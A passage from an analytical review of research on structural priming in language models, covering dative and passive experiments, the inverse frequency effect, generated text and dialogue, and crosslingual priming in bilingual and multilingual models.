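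In another experiment, they gave the model between one and five primes of the same structure, all with different words. The PE rose with every additional prime for all four structures. They compare this increase to few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task better after several worked examples in its input.

The comparison behind this result is uneven because it sets the target's probability after up to five matching primes against its probability after a single prime of the other structure. Five sentences from the templates also give the model evidence that the text consists of short, unconnected statements about nurses, beer and pilots, which would help it predict almost any target from the same templates. The rise from one prime to five therefore combines the effect of structure with that of general familiarity with the templates, the same problem that weakened the 84% drop in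 van Schijndel and Linzen's dative test. Comparing five matching primes with five non-matching ones would have been fairer.

The formula for the distance experiment has a similar gap, since it compares a four-sentence context with a single non-matching prime. The decline with distance is still informative because the context is four sentences long wherever the prime appears, but the absolute size of the PE is harder to interpret.

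### Noun phrases of different complexity

In all the experiments so far, a matching prime and target have the same sequence of word classes. A model that had memorised this sequence would show priming without representing phrases.

If a model represents phrase structure, a prime with "the awful tea from Spain" should work just as well as one with "the tea", because phrase structure rules apply to noun phrases of any length. If it matches flat sequences, the extra words should weaken priming. Experiments on people have found about the same amount of priming whether or not the noun phrases in the prime and target match in complexity.

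Sinclair and colleagues added an adjective, a phrase starting with "with" or "from", or both to one noun phrase in the prime, the target, or each. When they added material to both sentences, it had a different form in each. One active prime was "A lady with a red bag chased a minister", and the passive version of its target was "The juice was purchased by the child".

The PE remained positive for all four structures in all three conditions, though in several cases it was smaller than in the core set. After complex primes, for example, it fell clearly for passives but not for actives. They conclude that the model encodes some hierarchical information, and that part of the effect in the core set may have come from its simple, uniform sequences.

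The result rules out a model that matches only complete sequences of word classes, but few people would propose one. It is much weaker evidence against a model that matches short stretches of word classes, for two reasons.

First, only one noun phrase per sentence was complex. If that phrase was the subject, as in the sentence about the lady with the bag, everything from the verb onwards had the same word classes as in a simple sentence. Second, the short sequences that best distinguish the structures remain when words are added. A DO dative has a noun directly followed by a determiner in both "the lady the pot" and "the lady from Spain the pot", and a passive still has a form of "be", a participle and "by". A system that tracked such sequences would still show priming, though probably with a somewhat smaller effect because the added adjectives and prepositions blur the difference between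 the structures. GPT-2 Large showed roughly this pattern.

As with relative clauses, a more decisive test would compare sentences that have the same sequence of word classes but group the words into different phrases. "The nurse read the letter from the mayor" has the same sequence of word classes as "The nurse sent the letter to the mayor", but "from the mayor" is part of the noun phrase headed by "letter". If GPT-2 Large builds phrases, the first sentence should prime PO datives less than the second. Prime-LM does not include this comparison.

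*Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) makes a similar argument about text that models write themselves. About 70% of the primed completions were longer than their primes, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were not merely repeating a sequence of word classes. This evidence has the same limitation as greater complexity, since a longer sentence can still contain the same telling pairs.

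### Newer models and a harder kind of structure

Later work confirms that transformers prime without shared words, but the balanced pattern in GPT-2 Large is unusual. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) reused the dative core set on GPT-2 Large and on seven versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters each. The effect was most balanced in GPT-2 Large and least balanced in the chat version of Llama-2.

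In every model, items with a higher PE for the PO target tended to have a lower PE for the DO target, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. Only 26 to 38% of items had a positive PE for both targets. If the two effects were unrelated and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, both would be positive in 25% of items, and if they were negatively correlated, the share would be lower. The models therefore show some symmetric priming, but far less reliably than the definition requires.

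Part of this opposition is an artefact of the measure. The PO and DO versions of a target are identical up to the second noun, so any effect the primes have on those shared words raises one PE and lowers the other by the same amount. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the two versions diverge, the correlation in the Llama-2 chat model weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The remaining imbalance is real, and they attribute much of it to which words recur and how expected each structure is. Repeating words between prime and target, especially verbs and function words, made the effects larger and more balanced, but it also makes the test of abstract syntax less strict.

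Studies with other materials also find priming. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found it in multilingual transformers in every test within a single language. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna tended to complete sentences using the structure of the previous sentence. *Patterns of Priming in Production* used an automatic classifier to label completions from seven newer models, including versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Both kinds of dative were more frequent after a matching prime with unrelated words than after a dative of the other kind.

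Datives have such distinctive surface patterns that they can never be a very demanding test of abstraction. A 2025 conference abstract, *Evaluating LLMs for abstract linguistic generalization using English parasitic gaps*, used a construction whose distribution is much harder to infer from the words. In "Which novel did the reviewer read before criticizing?", the object of "criticizing" can be missing only because the object of "read" is missing too. Linguists call the second gap parasitic. "Which novel did the reviewer read and criticize?" also has two verbs without objects, but linguists do not analyse its second gap as parasitic.

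Shota Momma and colleagues had found that people who read a sentence with a parasitic gap were 11 percentage points more likely to produce one, while the similar question with "and" had no such effect. The researchers ran the same comparison on twelve models. For each prime, they measured how much more probable the model found a target with a parasitic gap than one with a pronoun ("before criticizing it"), and compared this with the figure after a neutral prime. Comparing odds in this way cancels out a general preference for one prime. All twelve models showed priming from parasitic gaps, but also from the question with "and".

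A second experiment did the reverse, using primes that contain parasitic gaps but look different from the target, such as "This is the park that every kid loves after playing in". People showed as much priming from these as from the similar-looking primes. Only five of the twelve models showed priming in the right direction from both types of relative clause tested, and in those five the effect was much smaller. The odds of a parasitic gap over a pronoun were on average 5.2 times as high after a similar-looking prime as after the neutral prime, but only 1.3 and 1.7 times as high after the two types of relative clause. The models were small and mostly several years old, so larger ones may do better.

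One of the five was Mamba, a recurrent network that has no attention and, like an LSTM, carries a state forward from word to word. Recurrence therefore does not prevent priming from context, so the training text is the more likely reason the two LSTMs showed none.

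## Do models prime the way people do?

Psychologists treat structural priming as evidence of abstract syntax partly because experiments on people have counted against simpler explanations. Bock showed in 1989, for instance, that primes with "for" work as well as primes with "to", so priming in people does not depend on repeating the preposition. This may not be true of language models. If a model's priming comes mostly from repeated prepositions, it has a different cause from priming in people, and it does not support the conclusion about abstract syntax that human priming may support. Researchers have therefore tested whether the factors that strengthen or weaken priming in people have the same effect in models.

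### Why unexpected structures prime more

Less expected structures prime people more strongly, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. English speakers use "give" more often in the DO form than in the PO form, so "The doctor gave a book to the judge" is less expected than "The doctor gave the judge a book." Hearing the first sentence increases later use of PO datives more than hearing the second increases later use of DO datives.

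Of the two main accounts of human priming, only the learning account predicts the stronger effect of surprising primes. If priming were just leftover activation, a prime would leave the same amount on its structure however surprising it was. A learner that corrects its predictions makes a larger correction after a larger error, so a surprising prime changes its later behaviour more. Many psychologists therefore see the effect as a sign that people learn from error while they listen. Activation could also contribute, but it cannot explain the effect alone.

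### Which words in the target carry the effect

Jumelet and colleagues looked for the inverse frequency effect in GPT-2 Large and seven models of about 7 billion parameters. First they asked where in the target sentence priming occurs. They split the Priming Effect (PE) into a contribution from each word:

PE(X, i) = log P(word i of target X | prime X, earlier words of target) − log P(word i of target X | prime Y, earlier words of target)

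Adding up these values over all the words gives the ordinary PE.

The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" first differ at the fifth word, where "ball" is the thing given and "boy" is the recipient. Experiments have found priming in people at this word, so a model that had picked up the order of roles from the prime should show it there too. When prime and target shared no words, however, the models' priming at the fifth word favoured one structure over the other. Balanced priming appeared one word later, at "to" in the PO target and "the" in the DO target.

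The prime and target in these pairs use different prepositions and articles, so the models did not simply copy a word. They generalised at least to the class of word that comes next. But a model that tracks only sequences of word classes would also show priming at the word after the second noun, which is a preposition in one structure and an article in the other. The location of the effect therefore fits phrase structure and flat sequences equally well.

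When prime and target shared their nouns, priming rose only at those nouns. When they shared the verb, priming rose at both nouns after the verb, even though those nouns were new. With a shared verb, a DO prime made the models more likely to predict a person just after the verb, and a PO prime made them more likely to predict a thing. This effect of repeating the verb resembles the lexical boost in people.

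### What predicts the size of the effect

Jumelet and colleagues then tested which properties of a pair of sentences predict how strongly it primes. They sampled 30,000 pairs, half of them without shared or related words and half with, and fitted a regression for each structure, counting only the words after the two versions of the target diverge. One predictor was the surprisal of the prime. Another was the preference of each verb for one structure, which they measured in the model itself:

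PO preference(v) = average of [log P(PO sentence) − log P(DO sentence)] over sentences with verb v

A positive score means the model gives the verb's PO sentences more probability than their DO counterparts. The table compares their main results with the human findings they cite.

| Property | Effect on priming in people | Effect on priming in the models |
|---|---|---|
| The prime is more surprising | Stronger | Stronger |
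| The prime's verb prefers the other structure | Stronger | Stronger |
| Prime and target share a verb | Stronger | Much stronger |
| Their nouns have similar meanings | Stronger | Slightly stronger |
| They share a preposition | No difference | Much stronger |
| Dative structure with the larger priming effect | PO | DO |

The first two rows show the inverse frequency effect. The second row is better evidence for it, because a verb's preference concerns the choice of structure, whereas surprisal measures how unexpected the whole sentence is, including its words. Surprising words alone do not seem to strengthen priming. Sinclair and colleagues found that nonsensical primes, which should be very surprising, weakened priming in GPT-2 Large.

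Models differ most clearly from people in their response to shared prepositions. Shared prepositions were among the strongest predictors of priming in both regressions, along with shared verbs and shared articles, but they make no difference to priming in people, in either production or comprehension. The regressions explained only 26% of the variation for PO targets and 23% for DO targets.

The difference in the last row may come from the same principle. In some studies of American English, DO datives are about twice as common as PO datives, so the PO is less expected for those speakers and ought to prime more. The models gave most verbs more probability in the PO form, so the DO is less expected for them. Models and people could then both respond more to the less expected structure, even though that structure is different for each. Jumelet and colleagues suggested verb preferences as a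 possible explanation but did not test it. They also found that the models' ranking of verbs from most DO-like to most PO-like varied a good deal from model to model and correlated only weakly with the human ranking.

### Changing the weights or only the context

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used the inverse frequency effect to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Some theorists have proposed that transformers do this through something equivalent to gradient descent as they process the examples. Zhou and colleagues accept the psychologists' argument that only learning from error can produce the inverse frequency effect. They reason that if a model shows the effect with its weights fixed, it must be computing some kind of error signal as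 it processes the prime.

They adapted the dative sentences of Prime-LM, using 22 verbs in the primes and pairing each prime with 50 targets that shared no words with it. For each verb they computed a PO bias, the share of probability that the model gives to the PO version of a sentence when the only alternative is the DO version:

PO bias(v) = average of P(PO) / (P(PO) + P(DO)) over sentences with verb v

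They then computed the same share for the target sentences after a prime with that verb. The inverse frequency effect predicts that this share should fall as the verb's PO bias rises, giving a negative slope after both DO and PO primes. A stronger PO bias makes a DO prime more surprising, so it should prime the DO more strongly, while a PO prime becomes less surprising and should prime the PO more weakly.

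Zhou and colleagues also made a second version of the sentences with a pronoun as the recipient, as in "A girl bought him a coffee". They had found, in about 160 million tokens of web text, that the recipient in a DO dative is most often a pronoun. All the models favoured the PO with full nouns and the DO with pronouns. The PO preference that Jumelet and colleagues found may therefore reflect their materials, which contain only full nouns, as much as the models.

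With the prime in the context and the weights unchanged, every model showed ordinary priming, but the slopes differed. The table gives the slopes on sentences with pronouns for five of the seven models. An asterisk marks a slope whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below zero.

| Model | Slope after PO primes | Slope after DO primes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
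| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | −0.078* | −0.078* |

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the PO share of the target after a DO prime is about 23% when the prime verb never takes the PO and about 14% when it always does. That difference of about 9 percentage points is sizeable next to ordinary priming, the gap between PO and DO primes, which is about 16 points for a verb that never takes the PO. The inverse frequency effect is therefore sizeable where it occurs, though each line is fitted to only 22 verbs.

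Larger models showed the effect more reliably, which Zhou and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis, since larger models are better at in-context learning. However, the slopes do not get steadily steeper with model size, and the largest model's slope after DO primes is no steeper than those of the Llama-2 models. With full nouns as recipients, the Llama-2 and GPT-3 slopes were also negative, but every confidence interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training data contained fewer such sentences. Another likely reason is that almost all the verbs favour the PO when the recipient is a full noun, and a slope is hard to estimate precisely when the verbs have similar biases.

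GPT-2 Small is the only model that they also primed by weight update. They trained it for ten steps on a single prime sentence, tested it on the target, and restored the original weights before the next prime. This much training on one sentence can damage a model, so they penalized any change in how well it predicted a fixed sample of web text. Both slopes were now negative, reliably so after DO primes. The same model had shown no inverse frequency effect when the same kind of prime was in its context.

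Zhou and colleagues expected an effect from the weight updates, because a badly predicted sentence produces a larger gradient and so a larger change to the weights. But they used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales the change to each weight by the size of its recent gradients, so a more surprising sentence does not automatically change the weights more. This makes the result a little more informative than the sanity check they intended.

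### Do the two kinds of priming measure the same thing?

GPT-2 Small evidently does not prime the way people do. Putting the prime in its context and updating its weights on the prime both produced more prepositional-object (PO) sentences after PO primes, but only the weight update was sensitive to how unexpected the prime was. LSTMs adapt readily when their weights change, but Zhou and colleagues, like Sinclair and colleagues before them, found no priming when they put the prime in an LSTM's context. Priming by context appears only if training has rewarded a model for using earlier sentences.

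In larger transformers, priming by context begins to resemble learning from error, since it is also sensitive to unexpected primes. Whether the two show this sensitivity for the same kinds of sentence is unknown, because Zhou and colleagues did not update the weights of any larger model. Findings from one method are therefore weak support for findings from the other. Dative priming in Llama-2, for example, does not strengthen the 2019 result about relative clauses in LSTMs.

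Jumelet and colleagues reported the inverse frequency effect from a regression that pooled GPT-2 Large with seven bigger models. Such a regression could easily show an effect that the smallest model lacks, so their result does not conflict with the other study, which found no such effect in GPT-2.

Whether the inverse frequency effect implies an error signal is open to question, because a model can respond more to rare structures without computing any error. Suppose that texts come in two equally common styles. With a verb that usually takes the PO, formal texts use the DO 5% of the time and informal texts 20%. With a verb that usually takes the DO, the figures are 75% and 90%. After one DO sentence with the first verb, the text is 80% likely to be informal. After one with the second verb, it is only 55% likely. If informal texts also use the DO more often with other verbs, the rarer prime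 should raise the probability of a DO target more. A model that has learned these proportions in training will show the inverse frequency effect simply by estimating the text's style.

Jumelet and colleagues suggest that a model could reproduce the result of human learning without learning in the same way. If people prime more strongly after unexpected structures, the text they write will contain that pattern, and a model trained to predict the text can learn it. To test this, Jumelet and colleagues recommend training models on artificial data with known statistics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns only behaviour and do not claim that models and people share a mechanism.

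### Comparing models with people directly

Most of these comparisons use published averages from people who saw different sentences than the model did. In 2026 Arabella Sinclair, Anastasia Klimovich-Gray and colleagues published a direct comparison, *Structural priming in humans and large language models*, in the *Journal of Memory and Language*. According to *Patterns of Priming in Production*, which cites it, models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words. We would expect this if repeated prepositions and articles affect models much more than they affect people. It also means that models are most likely to resemble people on materials that exclude shared function words, such as Prime-LM's core set.

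In the same comparison, people and models sometimes differed substantially on individual items, even in the direction of the effect. A model might show more priming than people after a PO prime on one item and less on another, and the averages could still agree. Agreement on averages is therefore a fairly weak test of whether priming has the same cause in people and models.

Human evidence is harder to obtain for relative clauses, the construction the 2019 experiment focused on. In a 2021 paper, Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen, two of that experiment's three researchers, studied how quickly readers get used to an unexpected structure. They found that readers do adapt, but so little that an experiment needs hundreds of participants to detect it. Much of the increase in reading speed in such experiments comes from practice with the task. Comparing how much adaptation carries over between several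 types of relative clause, as the LSTM experiment did, would require even more participants.

In 2024, Prasad and Linzen used SPAWN, a computer model of how people parse sentences, to turn two theories of syntax into predictions about priming. The theories differ on reduced relative clauses such as "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee". In the first theory, this is a full relative clause with "that was" left out. In the second, it is a smaller structure of its own. Prasad and Linzen tested the predictions on people, who read prime sentences and then completed others. Some of the second theory's predictions matched people's behaviour, but none of the first theory's did.

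The LSTMs treated passive relatives with and without "that was" as similar, but if people give the two different structures, they may not group them by passivity as the LSTMs did. SPAWN allows a more exact comparison than a general resemblance between types, because it yields a specific pattern of priming that can be checked against a theory's predictions.

### Priming in the text that models write

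A DO prime could raise the probability a model assigns to a DO target even if the model hardly ever writes one, because many other continuations are possible. *Patterns of Priming in Production* therefore tested generated text. Seven models (Phi-2 and two sizes each of Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3) received a prime such as "The prince saved the computer for the secretary" followed by the start of a new sentence, "A professor gave a". Each model continued by sampling words according to their probabilities, and the researchers kept the first complete sentence. Phi-2 continued with "paper to a student", producing a PO dative like the prime.

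The researchers used three baselines: no preceding sentence, a non-dative sentence, and a dative of the other kind. The third is the strictest because it controls for the chance that any dative encourages more datives. Completions of a given dative kind were more common after a prime of the same kind than under any baseline.

Whether the rarer structure primed more depends on whether priming is measured as an absolute or a relative increase. Without a prime, the models wrote few datives of either kind and fewer DOs than POs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a matching prime raises PO completions from 10% to 16% and DO completions from 2% to 5%. The PO gains more percentage points (6 against 3), but the DO gains more relative to its starting rate (150% against 60%). The models showed this pattern, although the PO's absolute advantage was only borderline significant against the strictest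 baseline.

The relative figure better matches the human literature because Mahowald and colleagues measure priming in log odds in their meta-analysis, and for a rare structure, a change in log odds is nearly the same as a change in the log of its rate. In the invented example, the log odds rise by 0.95 for the DO and 0.54 for the PO, so the rarer structure primes more, as the inverse frequency effect predicts. The researchers suggest instead that in production the models' preference for the PO partly dilutes the effect.

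The way they counted datives may have contributed to the split. They labelled the completions with an automatic classifier, which they checked against hand-labelled samples from three models. It found only 58 to 65% of the DO completions, and between 28 and 50% of the sentences it labelled PO were something else. If these errors are equally common in all conditions, missed DOs shrink the DO's absolute gain but not its relative gain. False POs add the same amount to the primed and unprimed rates, which shrinks only the PO's relative gain. Both errors push the results towards the reported pattern. A smaller study with careful hand labels throughout would show how much of that pattern is real.

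In a further condition, the new sentence began with the last person mentioned in the prime, as when "gave a toy to a man" preceded "The man sent the". This raised the rate of matching completions, most consistently for the DO. Priming in people is also stronger when sentences share words, but this condition both repeats a noun and connects the events into a story. The researchers say that further work must separate the two.

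They also found that completions matching the prime's structure repeated more of its words and were closer to it in meaning than other completions were. BLEU scores shared words and word sequences from 0 to 100. When prime and target were unrelated, Phi-2's matching completions averaged 6.7 and its other completions 4.3. With the repeated person, the averages were 10.1 and 5.1.

The researchers interpret this as a link between structural and lexical priming that may run in both directions, though they note that they have not shown causation. Some of the extra repetition comes from the structure itself. A PO completion and its PO prime both need a preposition, usually "to" or "for", so they are likely to share a word even if nothing else is repeated. This may be why the rise in word repetition was more robust for POs than for DOs. Counting only nouns and verbs would give a cleaner measure.

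### Priming in conversation

Experiments with datives test one choice between two structures, while a conversation involves hundreds of choices. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* measured reuse across all of them in 707 short English dialogues between two people, with models replacing one speaker from the sixth turn on. The sixteen Llama and Gemma models had from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training to answer requests and hold a conversation.

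An automatic parser converted every turn into a tree and listed its phrase structure rules, such as the rule that a verb phrase may consist of a verb and a noun phrase. The measure was whether the reply also used each rule found in the human turn. In addition to the control with an unrelated turn from another conversation, the original human reply provided a direct benchmark because the person and the model were answering the same words.

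All sixteen models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from the unrelated turn, with odds of reuse 2 to 4.3 times as high. Every instruction-tuned model overlapped more with the preceding turn than the human replies did, while the base models were at or slightly above the human level. Instruction tuning therefore seems at first to make a model imitate its partner's syntax more than a person would.

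Accounting for the length and complexity of the replies reverses that conclusion. A reply with more structure shares more rules with any turn, and the instruction-tuned models also overlapped more with the unrelated turns. With the number of different rules in the reply held constant, base models reused more from the preceding turn than instruction-tuned models did. The base models' odds of reuse were 2 to 2.5 times those of people. Five of the eight instruction-tuned models exceeded people by a smaller margin, and the other three did not differ detectably from people. Reply length also needed careful handling because models were limited to 40 tokens per reply and people had no limit.

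The extra overlap with the actual turn was larger for rarer rules in all sixteen models, including the smallest. This looks like the inverse frequency effect, and it appears in small base models, whereas Zhou and colleagues found nothing comparable in GPT-2. But the unrelated turn differs from the actual one in topic and vocabulary as well as structure, and rare rules may be tied to particular topics. A turn about prices or times of day contains unusually structured phrases, and the reply is likely to contain them too because it is on the same topic. The study therefore describes its result as overlap associated with the context, not as syntactic priming. Separating the two would require preceding turns that express the same content in different structures, as Bock's primes did, and natural dialogue does not provide these.

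## Does a structure in one language prime the same structure in another?

In bilingual speakers, a structure in one language primes the same structure in the other. In 2004 Robert Hartsuiker and colleagues found that Spanish-English bilinguals produced more English passives after a Spanish passive, such as "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" ("The truck is chased by the taxi"), than after a Spanish active. Psychologists have since reported similar effects for other structures and languages, and many of them conclude that bilinguals store parts of their two grammars together.

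The same cross-language design gives a stricter test of language models than priming within one language, where shared words, such as the "by" of English passives, have weakened much of the evidence. Spanish passives use "por" where English ones use "by", and "es" where English ones use "is". A model that only raises the probability of words it has just processed, or that counts word pairs like "by the", would therefore gain almost nothing from a prime in the other language.

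### What crossing languages leaves in place

Some vocabulary still overlaps between languages. "Taxi" is the same word in Spanish and English, as "is" is in Dutch and English. Languages with the same alphabet also share many word pieces. Related nouns and verbs should have little effect on a comparison by themselves, since both primes contain them, though they might strengthen an effect that has another cause.

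Word order is a more serious problem. The Dutch sentence "De kok toont een hoed aan de bokser" matches "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" word for word. Testing across languages avoids the problem of repeated words, but, as with the English datives, priming could still come from a flat sequence of word classes or from the order of gift and recipient.

Crosslingual priming could also come from the training data. Web text contains translations, and bilingual people mix languages when they write. A model could learn from such text that an English prepositional dative often follows a Dutch one, even if it represents the two structures separately.

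### Recurrent networks and a translation experiment

The LSTMs that Frank adapted had learned from both Dutch and English text, so he could also test priming between the languages. He used 120 Dutch sentences and English translations with the same structure. A prime with a comma made the ambiguous targets harder for the models both within and between languages. The regression coefficient was 0.031 for priming and only 0.002 for the reduction in priming when prime and target were in different languages.

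Priming may have weakened so little across languages because Dutch and English share a surface cue, the comma. If the models had learned from the prime that a comma tends to come before "and" or "en", the effect would be almost as strong across languages as within one. A shared representation of clauses would also explain the result, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

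Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Bilingual Sentence Processing*, trained a transformer and a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, to translate Chinese into English on 5.2 million sentence pairs. They then had both models translate 120 test sentences and scored each output against an English sentence that kept the structure of the Chinese original and one that did not. The transformer's accuracy was higher than the GRU's by 25.84% for prepositional datives and by 33.33% for actives.

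In this experiment the "prime" is the sentence the model is translating. Human translators often keep a passive as a passive, so training on their work rewards a model for copying the structure of the source. The experiment therefore measures how faithfully the two networks translate, and gives little evidence about whether a Chinese sentence would influence an unrelated English one. Zhang and colleagues anticipate this criticism and correctly reply that the models still had to choose among structures with the same meaning, but the training data had taught them which to choose. The GRU also had an attention mechanism, which makes the contrast between the two designs less clear.

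### Human experiments rerun on multilingual models

In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, James Michaelov and colleagues tested seven transformers on the sentences from eight crosslingual experiments on people. Five were XGLM models with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, and two were PolyLM models with 1.7 and 13 billion. Only the XGLM model with 4.5 billion parameters was deliberately trained on all the languages in the experiments. The other XGLM models were not deliberately trained on Dutch or Polish, nor the PolyLM models on Greek.

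They placed the prime before the target and, like Zhou and colleagues, computed the share of probability that went to one of the two possible targets. The priming effect is the difference between that target's share after one prime and its share after the other. This test is as lenient as those used on people, so it can also count a result as priming when Sinclair and colleagues would call it biased.

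The sentences included datives, passives and two ways of expressing possession, "the boy's scarf" and "the scarf of the boy". In four of the experiments, Michaelov and colleagues swapped primes and targets to test the opposite direction, for which there were no human results. The table shows how many of the seven models had significant priming.

| Language paired with English | Structure | Prime sentences | Models with priming into English | Models with priming from English |
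|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Datives | 192 | 6 | 7 |
| Dutch | Possessives | 192 | 7 | 7 |
| Spanish | Passives | 128 | 4 | 5 |
| Polish | Passives | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| Greek | Passives | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| German | Datives | 32 | 1 | 2 |

Priming was nearly universal between Dutch and English but rare between German and English. Similarity between languages does not easily explain this, since German is also a close relative of English. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the German effect was small in people too, perhaps because German restricts the use of the prepositional dative. A simpler explanation is that the Dutch experiments had six times as many primes as the German ones, so they could detect much smaller effects. Apart from a reversal between Polish and Greek, the success rate in the table is lower for languages with fewer sentences. Many of the failures may therefore be real effects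 that the tests were too weak to detect.

The Greek results best illustrate why it helps to test priming across languages, because a test within one language can show apparent structural priming in models that hardly know the language. The PolyLM models had no Greek in their intended training data, yet they showed priming from Greek passives to Greek passives. This is probably because every Greek passive in the materials contained the word "από" ("by"), and a model can learn from the prime alone that this word may come again. The PolyLM models showed no priming from Greek to English or from English to Greek. All five XGLM models, which had been exposed to Greek in training, showed priming from Greek to English.

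Repetition probably inflates the effects in better-known languages as well. For the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM, priming of Dutch datives was about 1.7 times as strong after Dutch primes as after English ones, relative to the variation between items. (This comes from the square roots of the two F statistics, 386 and 135.)

The Polish results are harder to interpret. Three XGLM models that were not meant to learn Polish showed priming from Polish to English, while the one trained on Polish did not. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the priming in the three models to Polish text accidentally included in their training data. From samples of a similar corpus, they estimate that this data contained between 1.5 and 33 million tokens of Polish, and between 1.8 and 153 million of Dutch. This can explain why the three models know some Polish, but not why the model trained on more Polish showed no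 priming. The test used 64 primes, so chance may have played a part.

### Bilingual models with a known history

When a model is trained on thirty languages with uneven amounts of data, researchers cannot tell whether an effect depends on the amount of data, the languages or stray text. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, therefore trained 16 small transformers with 124 million parameters each. Every model learned English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. For the first 64,000 training steps, each model received only one of its two languages, either English or the other. For the next 64,000, half of the models received an equal mix of both languages and the other half received only the new one.

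They also drew new combinations of primes and targets so that every language had 144 pairs, as many as Dutch. This removes the most obvious disadvantage of Polish and Greek, though reused sentences provide less independent evidence than new ones would.

Arnett and colleagues saved copies of the models throughout training to see when priming began. In the English-Dutch model that received a mix, they found no priming before the second language was introduced. Stable priming appeared as early as 600 steps afterwards, when the model had processed about 4.9 million tokens of the new language. In the corresponding Dutch-English model, priming emerged at the same time as a jump in accuracy on BLiMP, a larger set of sentence pairs like Marvin and Linzen's. Shared word pieces alone are an unlikely cause, because the two languages already share spellings before the model learns the second one, yet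 priming was absent at that stage.

The models that switched completely to a new language soon predicted the old one much worse. Even so, all the Dutch and Spanish models showed priming at the end of training, though the effects were smaller. Among the Polish models, only the one that had learned English first showed it, and none of the Greek models did. Arnett and colleagues conclude that sharing is more robust between similar languages.

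That conclusion fits the models that switched languages better than those that received a mix. In the mixed-language models, when the prime was in the model's first language and the target in its second, every test with English targets showed priming, including those with Polish and Greek primes. With English primes, the effect was significant for Dutch datives and Greek passives, and positive but not significant for Dutch possessives and Spanish passives. On the similarity account, Greek should have shown weaker priming than Spanish, because it differs from English in its alphabet and in how it forms the passive.

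The stronger effect with English targets is relevant to research with people. Bilinguals generally show more priming from their first language to their second, and psychologists have attributed this to the order of learning. But English is the second language of most participants in these experiments, so the effects of learning order and target language are hard to separate. Arnett and colleagues reversed the order in which models learned the languages, and English targets still showed more priming. They suggest this is because word order matters more in English than in Polish or Greek, which mark the subject and object with word endings and allow more flexible order. They also acknowledge that stray English in the other languages' training data may have contributed. When the models trained on Dutch first, their surprisal on English fell faster than the Dutch text alone should have allowed.

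### Priming after human amounts of text

In 2026, Salhan, Arnett and colleagues repeated the Dutch-English possessive experiment on newer models. Their *Beetle* suite contains modern transformers with 125 million parameters, trained on either 24 billion tokens of web text or 100 million tokens chosen to resemble the language a child encounters. Dutch was the first language, and they varied how English was introduced during training. The table shows how much surprisal fell after a matching prime, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

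| When the models received English | Share of English in training | Drop with 24 billion tokens | Drop with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout, in an even mix | 50% | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| From halfway, rising to half of the mix | 25% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| From halfway, rising to two thirds | 33.5% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Throughout, in occasional bursts | 20% | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| In the last fifth, rising to half | 10% | 1.08 | 0.57 |

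All the effects were significant except one, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (0.97, p = 0.051). A drop of 1 nat means a sentence is about 2.7 times as probable, so the effects correspond to factors between 1.8 and 3.9. The weakest effects were in models trained on only 10 or 20 million tokens of English. In models trained on 24 billion tokens, the share of English made no clear difference, presumably because even a tenth of that is enough.

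Training on 240 times as much text did not produce consistently stronger priming. The models acquire whatever they share between Dutch and English early, which agrees with the 4.9 million tokens in the 2025 experiment. However, the two sets of training text also differ in kind, and Salhan and colleagues trained one model per configuration. They tested one construction in the language pair where priming had always been easiest to find, so the result is a useful replication but doesn't extend the evidence to harder cases.

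### When the prime is a translation

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on English, either after or together with one of 15 other languages, from German to Japanese. Because mixed-language text could teach a model to connect the two languages directly, they discarded sentences in which more than 5% of the words seemed to belong to another language. This removed about 48 million sentences for Indonesian alone.

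They took pairs of sentences from BLiMP, translated the grammatical one into the bilingual model's other language, and placed the translation before the English pair. They then counted the pairs that the bilingual model got right and an English-only model got wrong, and the reverse. Translations into German, French or Spanish tended to help the models, while those into Japanese, Korean or Thai pushed them towards the ungrammatical sentence. Across the 15 languages, both benefit and harm correlated with syntactic distance from English, a score based on features such as basic word order.

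A translation shares its meaning with the target as well as its structure, so Issam and colleagues also tried priming with a sentence from the same BLiMP category but with different vocabulary, and with a sentence from an unrelated category. These two primes helped almost equally, and both helped less than the translation. A translation with its words scrambled corrected about as many of the English-only model's mistakes as the intact one, but caused many more new ones. They conclude that syntactic structure without related words or meaning is not enough to produce reliable transfer.

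These tests measure different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the other studies. In the dative experiments, both targets are grammatical and the prime has the structure of one of them. In many BLiMP pairs, the two sentences have the same structure and differ only in, for example, whether the verb agrees with its subject, so a prime of the same type should favour neither. The null result is therefore weak evidence against structural priming between languages. It does show that the effects of translated primes, including their relation to syntactic distance, depend heavily on words and meaning, so they cannot count as evidence of a purely structural link.

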